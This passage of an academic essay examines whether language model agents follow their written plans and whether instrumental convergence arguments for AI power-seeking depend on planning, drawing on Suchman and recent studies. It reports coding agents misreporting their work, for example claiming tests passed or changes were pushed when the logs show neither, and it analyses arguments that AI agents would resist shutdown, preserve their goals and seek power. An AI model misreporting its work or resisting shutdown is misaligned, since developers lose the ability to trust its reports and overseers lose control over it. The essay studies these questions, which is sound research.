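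Suchman also held that people describe their actions afterwards as carrying out a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for something similar in the final message that each agent wrote to its developer. They measured how much of the report's sequence of actions fitted the plan, and subtracted how much of it fitted the log:

LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where R is the sequence in the report. The median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan and not the log, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. They see this as the reconstruction that Suchman described.

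However, part of the correlation is built into the measures. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot share more with the plan than with the log. It can do so only when the agent drops steps, so some positive correlation would probably appear even if agents wrote their reports without regard to their plans. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the problem. They could estimate its size by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and recalculating the correlation.

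Their individual examples are more persuasive. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Both agents reported steps that they should have taken but had not.

### Plans supplied by someone else

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that agents received in their instructions. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent. The runs used four language models and bugs from real software projects. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. In seven other settings, they removed the plan, left out a phase (two settings), added something (two settings), changed the order of the phases,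 or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

The study's compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: how many of the planned phases the agent carried out, how many it carried out in the right order, and how far it kept to phases in the plan. An agent that finds the code and patches it without writing any tests scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives an overall score of about 0.63.

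With three of the models, the agent followed the plan more closely on bugs it fixed than on bugs it failed to fix, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 mini tended slightly the other way. It often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was presumably less likely to fix. Closer compliance can therefore indicate that a task is difficult, as well as help the agent complete it.

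The changes to the plan are better evidence, because the researchers made them deliberately while keeping the bugs the same. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps generally raised success rates, perhaps because the original instructions had less influence once error messages and file contents filled the context.

Agents often did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Some of this had little to do with planning, because DeepSeek-R1 frequently stopped writing its commands in a valid format when the plan left out reproducing the bug. But GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a smaller coding model, also did worse with this plan. Both reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with one that omitted this phase, so the incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit.

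The standard plan also did harm sometimes. Liu and colleagues inspected bugs that the agents fixed only when they had no plan, and found that the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug had led the agents to write a faulty test. The agents then spent the rest of the run trying to write a patch that would pass this test.

### Does the written plan cause the action?

Departing from the plan made no detectable difference in one study, while following it was associated with success in the other. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies examined different kinds of plan. An agent that writes its own plan before reading much of the code is partly guessing, and may have good reason to drop a step once it knows more. The four-phase plan, by contrast, summarises what programmers have found useful for almost any bug. The studies also measured success differently, one by whether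 developers later changed the code and the other by whether the agent resolved the issue.

Neither study shows what caused any particular action. Devstral-small went through the four phases in most runs even without a plan, so when it does the same with a plan, an observer cannot tell whether it is following the plan or its training. The same doubt applies to the robot that always clears the table.

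To separate the effect of a model's written reasoning from the effect of its situation, researchers have to change the text and keep the situation fixed. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using a model that had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second choice of move was correct. If the model had been giving less than a 70% probability to the move it eventually made, its preference switched to the suggested move every time. At 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

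They also found that when they added no sentences, the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. Much of the text after that may be closer to justifying the decision than to making it, although added sentences could still reverse the decision.

Old text influences what an agent does, so it can mislead the agent as well as guide it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small models move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The system sometimes announced that it had switched a file's lock, without giving the new setting. In one test, the context included a correct note that a file was unlocked, and then the file became locked. When the model Qwen3-8B had to act without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers had removed its earlier notes. New reasoning made it respond more to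 the change, but it still moved the file in 21 cases, a problem similar to the one Shakey had with closed doors.

These experiments involved reasoning about single actions, not multi-step plans, but they show that what a language model agent writes can change what it does next.

### When planning pays

Planning costs time and can make an agent erratic. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, had a language model play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search a network of locations it could only partly see. They made it write a new plan at every step, at longer intervals, or never. It did best in between. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most, rather like the canoeist who keeps steering for whichever gap is nearer. On their account, an agent should replan only when

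expected gain from a new plan > cost of writing it + cost of delay + cost of instability

This is close to Bratman's reason for not reconsidering a booked holiday whenever a better offer might have come along.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary was unreliable because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had more success training a smaller model, first on examples of planning and then by reinforcement learning. As the agent got better at the game during reinforcement learning, the share of plans it completed rose from 16% to 20%, and the share it appropriately replaced rose from 35% to 41%, as assessed by another language model. The trained agent could also follow plans written by people, and with those plans it collected diamonds, which it never did on its own.

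Plans can help agents complete tasks they would otherwise fail. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, selected 158 web-browsing tasks that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. Agents with plans solved 45 of these at least once. That total overstates the benefit of planning, because it pools results from many combinations of models and plan formats, each with five more attempts at every task. But the best single combination solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once in its five attempts, which is harder to attribute to luck.

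Developers can also make an agent keep to its plan by building the plan into the scaffold. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with leaving the plan only in the context. The table gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that each of three models completed.

| How the agent used a plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
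|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan left in the context | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Scaffold enforces a fixed plan | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Scaffold revises the plan after each step | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Scaffold hands out subgoals | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Scaffold tries several plans and picks one result | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

Putting a plan in the model's context helped only slightly. Enforcing a fixed plan greatly improved the weakest model's results but hardly affected Qwen's, and all three models did better when the scaffold revised the plan during the task. The largest figures overstate the value of structure, because an agent that tries several plans also gets several chances at the task.

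When the plan was only in the context, agents carried out all its steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, and did so less often when the plan was longer. These figures depend on a program that matched actions to steps. On a sample of runs, its matches agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other. Suchman's view of instructions would lead us to expect this weak agreement.

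### Testing plans against the rules

An agent may fail because it abandons a good plan or because its plan could never have worked. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) separated these possibilities using the preconditions and effects of classical planning. It described 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable, and used a hidden formal version of each to check whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

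When a model had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to act one step at a time, the best result was 40%. This is odd, because an agent could always write the full plan first and then carry it out. The agents could also check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended because they attempted something impossible, which the rules treated as a failure of the whole run. The models recognised an unsolvable task less than 10% of the time, whether planning or acting.

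An agent can evidently act step by step without responding to its circumstances. These agents had no fixed plan, but they still acted on assumptions that a quick check would have corrected.

The four models in this test were older and had not learned to reason at length before answering. Newer models plan much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a harder set of 360 formal planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. It solved 231 even after they replaced every meaningful name with random characters. Some of its plans ran to hundreds of steps. They tested only complete plans written in advance, so the results do not show whether newer models look more often before they act.

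### Agents that learned from people

The evidence on language model agents supports the same reading of "plans are resources" as the evidence on people. The agents' plans are incomplete and the agents often depart from them, but changing a plan changes what an agent does, so it is false that these plans cause nothing.

But this result is partly due to how the agents were engineered. The usual scaffold lets the model ignore its plan, whereas some of the scaffolds that Oota and colleagues built do not. Engineers can choose how closely an agent follows its plan, so the behaviour of agents with the usual scaffold is weak evidence about whether all purposeful action must be situated.

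The agents' reports are also weak evidence about people, because language models learn from what people have written, including plans, instructions and accounts of finished work. If Suchman is right that people describe their actions as more planned than they were, a model trained on those descriptions would learn to do the same. Its reports would then reflect a human writing habit, and would not be independent evidence that accounts of action generally overstate planning. For the same reason, a planning theorist cannot easily cite an agent that writes "first I will read the file" as evidence that thinking consists of planning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that they cannot tell whether the drift in the agents' reports comes from training on coherent narratives, from a habit of summarising the plan, or from something else.

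Researchers could compare agents with people by asking programmers to write down a plan, recording everything they do on the computer, collecting their summaries afterwards and applying the same formulas. If programmers abandoned about as many steps as the agents, this would establish the resemblance but not its cause.

An agent that leaves its written plan may be improvising from what it has just read, or it may be following a plan that it never wrote down, as the Sokoban networks did. The written record alone would still not show which it is doing.

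## What instrumental convergence assumes about agents

Whether an agent improvises or follows an unwritten plan matters for instrumental convergence only if the thesis depends on planning. Its developers made different assumptions about planning, and the best-known mathematical version makes none.

### Three statements of the thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the instrumental convergence argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". In its opening, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, Omohundro warns that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions. These behaviors would follow from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", without anyone programming them. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning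 that they would be present unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

Omohundro's list of drives includes being rational and preserving one's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. So he had in mind an agent that already has a goal and becomes more consistent in pursuing it. His phrase "goal driven" does not specify how the agent chooses its actions.

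The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in 2012, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He held that obtaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals and in many situations, and concluded that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In the version from his 2014 book, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, "many intelligent agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". By "situated" Bostrom presumably meant only that the agents are in some situation, not that they act as Suchman thought people do.

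Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, roughly that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent could be very good at reasoning from ends to means without caring about human welfare. Bostrom's agents therefore need final goals and some skill at finding means to them. Planning is the obvious way to have that skill, but his statement does not require it.

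Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes planning a condition of its argument. The argument covers highly capable systems that engage in "agentic planning" and have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models of the world are good enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people. If such a system plans in pursuit of a flawed objective and therefore behaves in ways its designers did not intend, Carlsmith expects that, by default, it would also seek power in ways they did not intend.

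### How much planning Carlsmith requires

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans" to achieve its objectives, using models of the world. This sounds like the planner and executive that Agre and Chapman attacked, but his definition is considerably looser. He says we usually think of planning as selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly, using a model of how actions lead to outcomes. To qualify, a system only has to do something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. He imposes no "specific constraints on the cognitive algorithms or forms of representation".

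His standard examples are human, such as planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. He knows that people dispute whether humans think like this, and he accepts that much of what we do is more like pulling a hand away from a hot stove. But he thinks behaviour that follows simple underlying rules can still be planning, because all complex thinking is built from simple steps. He also doesn't assume that the agent plans all the time, or that its objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances.

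A language model that produces a business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it uses the plan to choose actions that promote an objective of its own. MuZero is an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but a model of a board game gives it no strategic awareness. Thermostats and forest fires are not agentic planners. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft. It uses flexible strategies over long periods, but he could not tell how much it acted on anything like a representation of long-term consequences.

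His test is whether we can predict what a system will do from its objective and what it knows. The box robot with six rules passes when the door is open or closed but unlocked, but fails when the door is locked and a key hangs nearby. Carlsmith's argument assumes agents that would use a new means, such as the key, when it became useful. An agent might do this by planning, or it might have learned a policy from situations varied enough that the policy also works in new ones.

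Carlsmith names this looseness as one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. He needs to predict that a system will seek power if power would serve its objectives and its models allow it to recognise this. If "planning" is defined weakly enough to cover almost any capable system, that prediction may not be justified.

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. If a system reliably promotes some outcome in many complex circumstances, and we have reason to think it will also do so in a new circumstance where power would promote that outcome, we should expect it to seek power there. This version requires only an agent that is goal-directed in the behavioural sense. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger with planning, and that the footnote's version is less convincing for a system that learned to promote the outcome without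 visibly seeking power during training.

Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that gives some idea of what such behaviour looks like. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. Both teams learned to control resources because it helped them win, though Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning they did. The experiment shows that learned policies can converge on the same means, but nobody was trying to discourage the agents from controlling resources, and the game offered few other ways to win.

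### A choice among four outcomes

A small example helps show whether the thesis needs plans. An agent's first move takes it either to outcome A, where the task ends, or to a junction from which it can go on to B, C or D. We don't know how much the agent values each outcome, so suppose the four values are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the four lie beyond the junction, so an agent that always does what is best for its goal has a 75% chance of going there.

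If the junction leads to *n* outcomes instead of three, the chance is

P(junction is the better move) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, it is 99%. If A is the outcome in which somebody switches the agent off, and the other outcomes are things the agent could do while still running, the same calculation becomes an argument that most agents would avoid being switched off.

The agent doesn't need a plan to behave like this. If C is the best outcome, the whole policy fits in a table with two rows.

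| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Start | Go to the junction |
| Junction | Go to C |

An agent that looks up its moves in a table makes the same moves here as a planner that worked backwards from C. But it never compares the outcomes, and nothing in the table represents the advantage of having options. Filling in the table still required information about which outcome was best.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind for the decision problems used in reinforcement learning. Their theorems are about optimal policies, which achieve the highest return for a given reward function. The policies they consider assign an action to each state, as the table does, so the theorems hold whether or not the agent has a stored plan.

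They also don't assume that the values are independent. Instead, they take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. The values 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Outcome A gets the 10 in six of them, so the junction is the better first move in the other 18. In larger environments, the proof depends on swapping rewards. If one part of the environment contains a copy of another part, every reward function that favours the smaller part has a swapped version that favours the larger. At least half of the versions that favour one or the other therefore favour the larger part. This is the kind of count Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

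They define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could get from it, over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the best return available from state *s* under the reward function *R*, including R(*s*), the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot affect that reward. The fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, and each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

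"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a result about shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, the best policy for such an agent avoids ending up in any one state it can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

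The bias is weaker for an agent that cares less about the future. In the small case, B, C and D take one more step to reach than A. If the values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that the junction is the better move is 0.75 × γ. This is 67.5% when γ is 0.9 and falls to 50%, which means no bias, when γ is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues accept that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Clark also describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This argument is also mathematical, and it assumes that the agent learns a goal.

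### From useful to pursued

Bostrom moves in a single sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Some things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

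Only the last would justify fears of catastrophe. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Gallow also says that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he would rather have the time and would probably fail. Carlsmith uses a similar example to argue the other way. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. On his account, people seem uninterested in power largely because it is hard for them to get, and a much more capable agent might get it easily.

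Gallow is suspicious of this reply because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so we cannot assume an agent's costs are low if we know nothing about its desires. He is right about costs such as harm to other people, which matters only to an agent that cares about them. But the risk of failure counts against pursuing almost any goal, and greater ability reduces that risk.

How much value the agent loses by going to the junction makes a large difference, even in the four-outcome case. If the values are again evenly spread and the loss is a quarter of the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes, the chance that the junction is the better move drops from 75% to about 50%.

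### How weak the bias is

Gallow concedes a lot to Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she would be more likely to choose some actions than others. If she has *n* options, he counts her as biased towards any option she has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing. This is a low bar, since with ten options an 11% chance would count.

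J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" considers Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. It finds that Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep her desires from changing, or give her more choices later on. It finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources.

If Sia faces a single decision between living and dying, with nothing to choose afterwards, random desires favour each equally often. Gallow explained in an online discussion of the paper that her desires are about how the world turns out, and a world without her might satisfy them. When there are later choices to make, the bias towards having more of them will often favour survival, since dead agents have none. It won't always do so, because an agent might survive only by shutting itself in a vault where it can do very little.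 Gallow also points out that gathering resources can be counterproductive. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

The obvious reply is that engineers don't choose goals at random. They build agents to do jobs, and most jobs require the agent to keep running until it finishes. The box robot can't fetch the box if somebody switches it off. Clark similarly argues that being shut down lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time, so we don't need to know how goals are distributed. He concedes that without knowing the size of the effect we have "an incentive, not a prediction". I would not take the reply further, because engineers can also choose a goal that includes accepting shutdown.

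Tarsney argues that even a weak tendency to seek power may be bad enough, since a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is hard to dispute, but a 50% chance that an agent will choose more power when it loses nothing by doing so is much less alarming than a 50% chance that it will try to take over.

### When power can be ranked

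Tarsney also tries to define power without mentioning the agent's goal. He measures it by the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles with particular probabilities. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another offers and something more. If the position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

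Survival passes this test if a living agent could always do nothing and get the same results as a dead one. Tarsney admits that this assumption is an idealisation. It also explains why he can defend survival as a convergent goal and Gallow does not, since Gallow allows an agent to care whether it exists.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, and then the ranking can fail. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict which position in a pair an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof holds for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves an equal chance of each of the other three. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the expected value of each position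 for two agents.

| How the agent values the four outcomes | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please, because it finds only one outcome bad, wants the power to prevent that outcome. An agent that finds only one outcome good wants the power to promote it. No single sense of "more powerful" predicts which position each agent will choose, so we need to know something about the kind of goals an agent has to predict what it will do.

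The exception is a position of nearly absolute power, from which an agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would want such a position, unless their prospects were already very good or reaching it required a very large sacrifice. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power. It may be much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

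He leaves open whether an agent that gains power must take it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, power is probably at least partly a contest.

### What the theorems do not show

Thorstad's first of three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues is that their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is only a conjecture. An agent could indeed resist being switched off without wanting to disempower humanity, but people who can no longer switch off a capable agent have already lost an important form of control over it.

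He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best under most reward functions, which would be an easy solution to the danger. Anyone who doubts that this would work presumably thinks an agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, but then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

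The four-outcome case has the same weakness. If B, C and D always have equal values, the junction is the better move only half the time. Thorstad's objection is a good argument against simply counting states, but it is weaker where the outcomes really differ, as they do for a system that could go on to do many different things in the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by reassigning its rewards. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, because his values came from his upbringing and were not assigned at random. Thorstad expects training to shape the values of advanced AI systems in a similar way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was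 to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Carlsmith had already distinguished between understanding an objective and pursuing it, since a system might know exactly what its designers want and still pursue something else. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the proposal, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do. The coding agents that reported tests they had never run show that a model's words and actions can differ. But the theorems of Turner and colleagues cannot settle the matter either, because they do not model training. How far training narrows the range of goals an agent might end up with is an empirical question.

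### Five premises

These arguments also hold the agent's goal fixed. Turner and colleagues work out the best policy for an unchanging reward function, and Tarsney assumes agents that are certain their values will not change. Bostrom thought that agents would protect their goals, because an agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it later stops wanting them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow's second bias gives Bostrom some support, but a bias does not guarantee that goals stay stable, so it is safer to treat stable goals as a separate assumption.

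The full route from having a goal to seeking power then has five premises, though not every version of the argument uses all of them:

1. Explicit planning: the agent represents a series of steps towards its goal and uses this representation to choose its actions. Carlsmith's definition is looser, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not need this premise at all.
2. Stable final goals: what the agent pursues for its own sake stays the same for long enough that power gained now will still be useful to it later.
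3. Long-range steering: the agent's present actions reliably favour outcomes that are many steps away, whether it predicts those outcomes or has learned a policy that leads to them. Carlsmith expects agents with short-term objectives to have weaker incentives to seek power, although a very capable one could do a lot of harm in a short time.
4. Usefulness of power: in the circumstances the agent is actually in, more power would help it to achieve its final goal.
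5. Actual pursuit of power: the agent takes opportunities to gain power, despite the costs, the risk of failure and anything else it cares about. A catastrophe would also require it to go much further than most people do.

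## Which premises the critique reaches

Suchman wrote her thesis more than twenty years before Omohundro's paper. Nobody seems to have applied her critique to each premise of instrumental convergence in turn, though several writers have made parts of the argument. What follows is a reconstruction, except where it names an author.

### What critics have argued in print

Chapman declared in 1989 that plans were not necessary, "or necessarily useful", in activity, but he still worries about AI risk. Many people dismiss that risk because they think machines can't have real goals or intentions. In his book *Better without AI*, Chapman (2023) replies that agency is a nebulous idea, and that taking "real" agency out of the frightening scenarios does not seem to remove the danger. In a later chapter he warns that people who look only for human-like agency may overlook AI systems that do similar harm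 in inhuman ways. He also complains that speculation about autonomous AI relies on simplistic theories of motivation.

In her 2023 essay *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman asks how AI came to seem like a single thing, including to people who argue about it. She thinks that even hostile arguments about "AI" can strengthen this impression, and she would rather people examined particular techniques, where organisations use them and what effects they have. She questions what to make predictions about more than she responds to any particular prediction.

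Other critics doubt that AI systems are well modelled as optimising goals. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) for this doubt and points out that many arguments for instrumental convergence assume such optimisation. They often assume expected-utility maximisation, which means always choosing the option with the best average result by the agent's own ranking. The usual defence is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. An agent that prefers Edinburgh to the cottage, the cottage to Paris, and Paris to Edinburgh might pay a pound for each swap and end up with the trip it started with, three pounds poorer. Training would presumably remove such a weakness.

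Bales argues that this defence fails, and Tarsney is also sceptical of it, although his own proofs assume agents that maximise expected utility. One reason to doubt the defence is that an agent could avoid the loss without changing its inconsistent preferences, by remembering the earlier swaps and refusing the last one. Bratman's agents can do this because their earlier decisions rule out some options, but Tarsney's agents cannot because they choose without regard to their past choices.

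### Explicit planning

If Suchman is right, capable agents do not generally act by forming a plan and carrying it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have an answer to this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they accept that an AI has no wants of its own but think people can reason about it as though it did. The post questions that step.

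In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition of goal-directedness is behavioural, so it leaves open whether the AI has a plan, a policy or something else inside it.

The Trukese navigator fits this definition well. As Suchman describes him, he has no charted course, yet he still reaches the island in different winds and currents. Someone trying to keep him away from it could not safely rely on his lack of a chart. If anything, the European navigator would be easier to stop, because he has to change his plan before he can respond. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore loses little by dropping explicit planning, as long as it keeps some other reason to expect the agent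 to find new means to its goal.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. It calls such systems pseudo-agents. All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents, because perfect maximisation would require more computation than any physical system can do. They differ by degree, from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to much more capable systems.

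The behavioural reply is strongest about obstacles similar to those the agent has already overcome. The navigator's record is good reason to think he will get past the next storm, but it is very little evidence about whether he would steal a faster canoe. Similarly, a box robot that has got through a thousand closed doors will probably get through the next one, but we have no reason yet to expect it to disable its off switch. Success in very varied situations better supports predictions about new ones, so the reply becomes more persuasive as AI systems become more general.

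*Social agency*, an online essay drafted in 2023, makes the more radical claim that what looks like long-term planning in people is a collection of separate habits they learn from each other. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead may be doing what the people around them do, while another person who likes cake just as much never thinks of it. Most school leavers look at universities because that is normal at their age. The essay concludes that there is no reason to expect "a simple core of agency" that training might suddenly produce in a machine.

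The essay's evidence is introspection, and the author admits to knowing little about the relevant fields. Suchman would also distrust people's reports of why they act. But the essay resembles Agre and Chapman's guess that children learn to use plans by collaborating with others. The author says goal-directed habits spread because people who had them did better. One example is the role of company founder, which comes with a whole set of such habits. Language models learn from what people write, so a model trained on the writings of founders could learn to raise money first without ever working out why money is useful.

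### Stable final goals

Suchman's remark that people often identify their goal only after coming upon it could be a much more serious challenge to goal-directed models. If goals form in the situation, there may be no fixed final goal from which to derive useful means. Someone who attributes a goal to the agent beforehand and deduces its behaviour from that goal would then repeat the mistake Suchman saw in the planning model, with a goal in place of the plan.

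Her evidence for this was thin even for people, and machines might be different. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* replies that an AI need not share the messiness of human psychology, because in standard reinforcement learning the model learns to optimise an externally specified reward function, so its final goals are distinct from its instrumental goals. A commenter in an online discussion called this confused, which seems right. An agent trained on a clearly specified reward function can still learn messy goals, like the robot that was rewarded for fetching a box and learned to fetch whatever stood under the window.

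Shard theory, developed within AI safety, gives this untidiness a structure. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). Turner was also the first author of the theorems about optimal policies, which assume a fixed reward function. According to shard theory, reinforcement gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than a single goal, and each shard becomes active in circumstances like those in which it formed.

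In shard theory's example, a baby who enjoys some juice acquires a shard, a tendency to reach for juice when it is in front of them, rather than the aim of getting as much sweetness as possible. As the child learns to predict more of the world, the same shard can favour more elaborate behaviour, such as going to the kitchen where the juice is. Other shards form around toys, parents and friends, and what the child wants at any moment depends on which shards the situation has activated.

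Shard theory is close to Suchman's view in making wants depend on circumstances. However, a shard is a lasting product of past reinforcement inside one agent, while Suchman thinks the meaning of an action depends partly on other people. Shard theory also leaves plenty of room for planning, because shards can influence which plans the agent adopts. *Social agency* calls the theory "exactly wrong" because its author thinks people get their planning from others rather than building it up from reflexes.

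*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for context-dependent goals. It studies a small neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes the network's goal in every maze.

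The argument for instrumental convergence fails for an agent without a stable final goal, but such an agent may still pursue the means that the argument predicts. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on most of human knowledge would make such a simple mistake. But the agent pursued a means, keys, because collecting them had led to reward in the past, without deriving their usefulness from any goal. A more capable agent could come to seek money or computer access in the same way.

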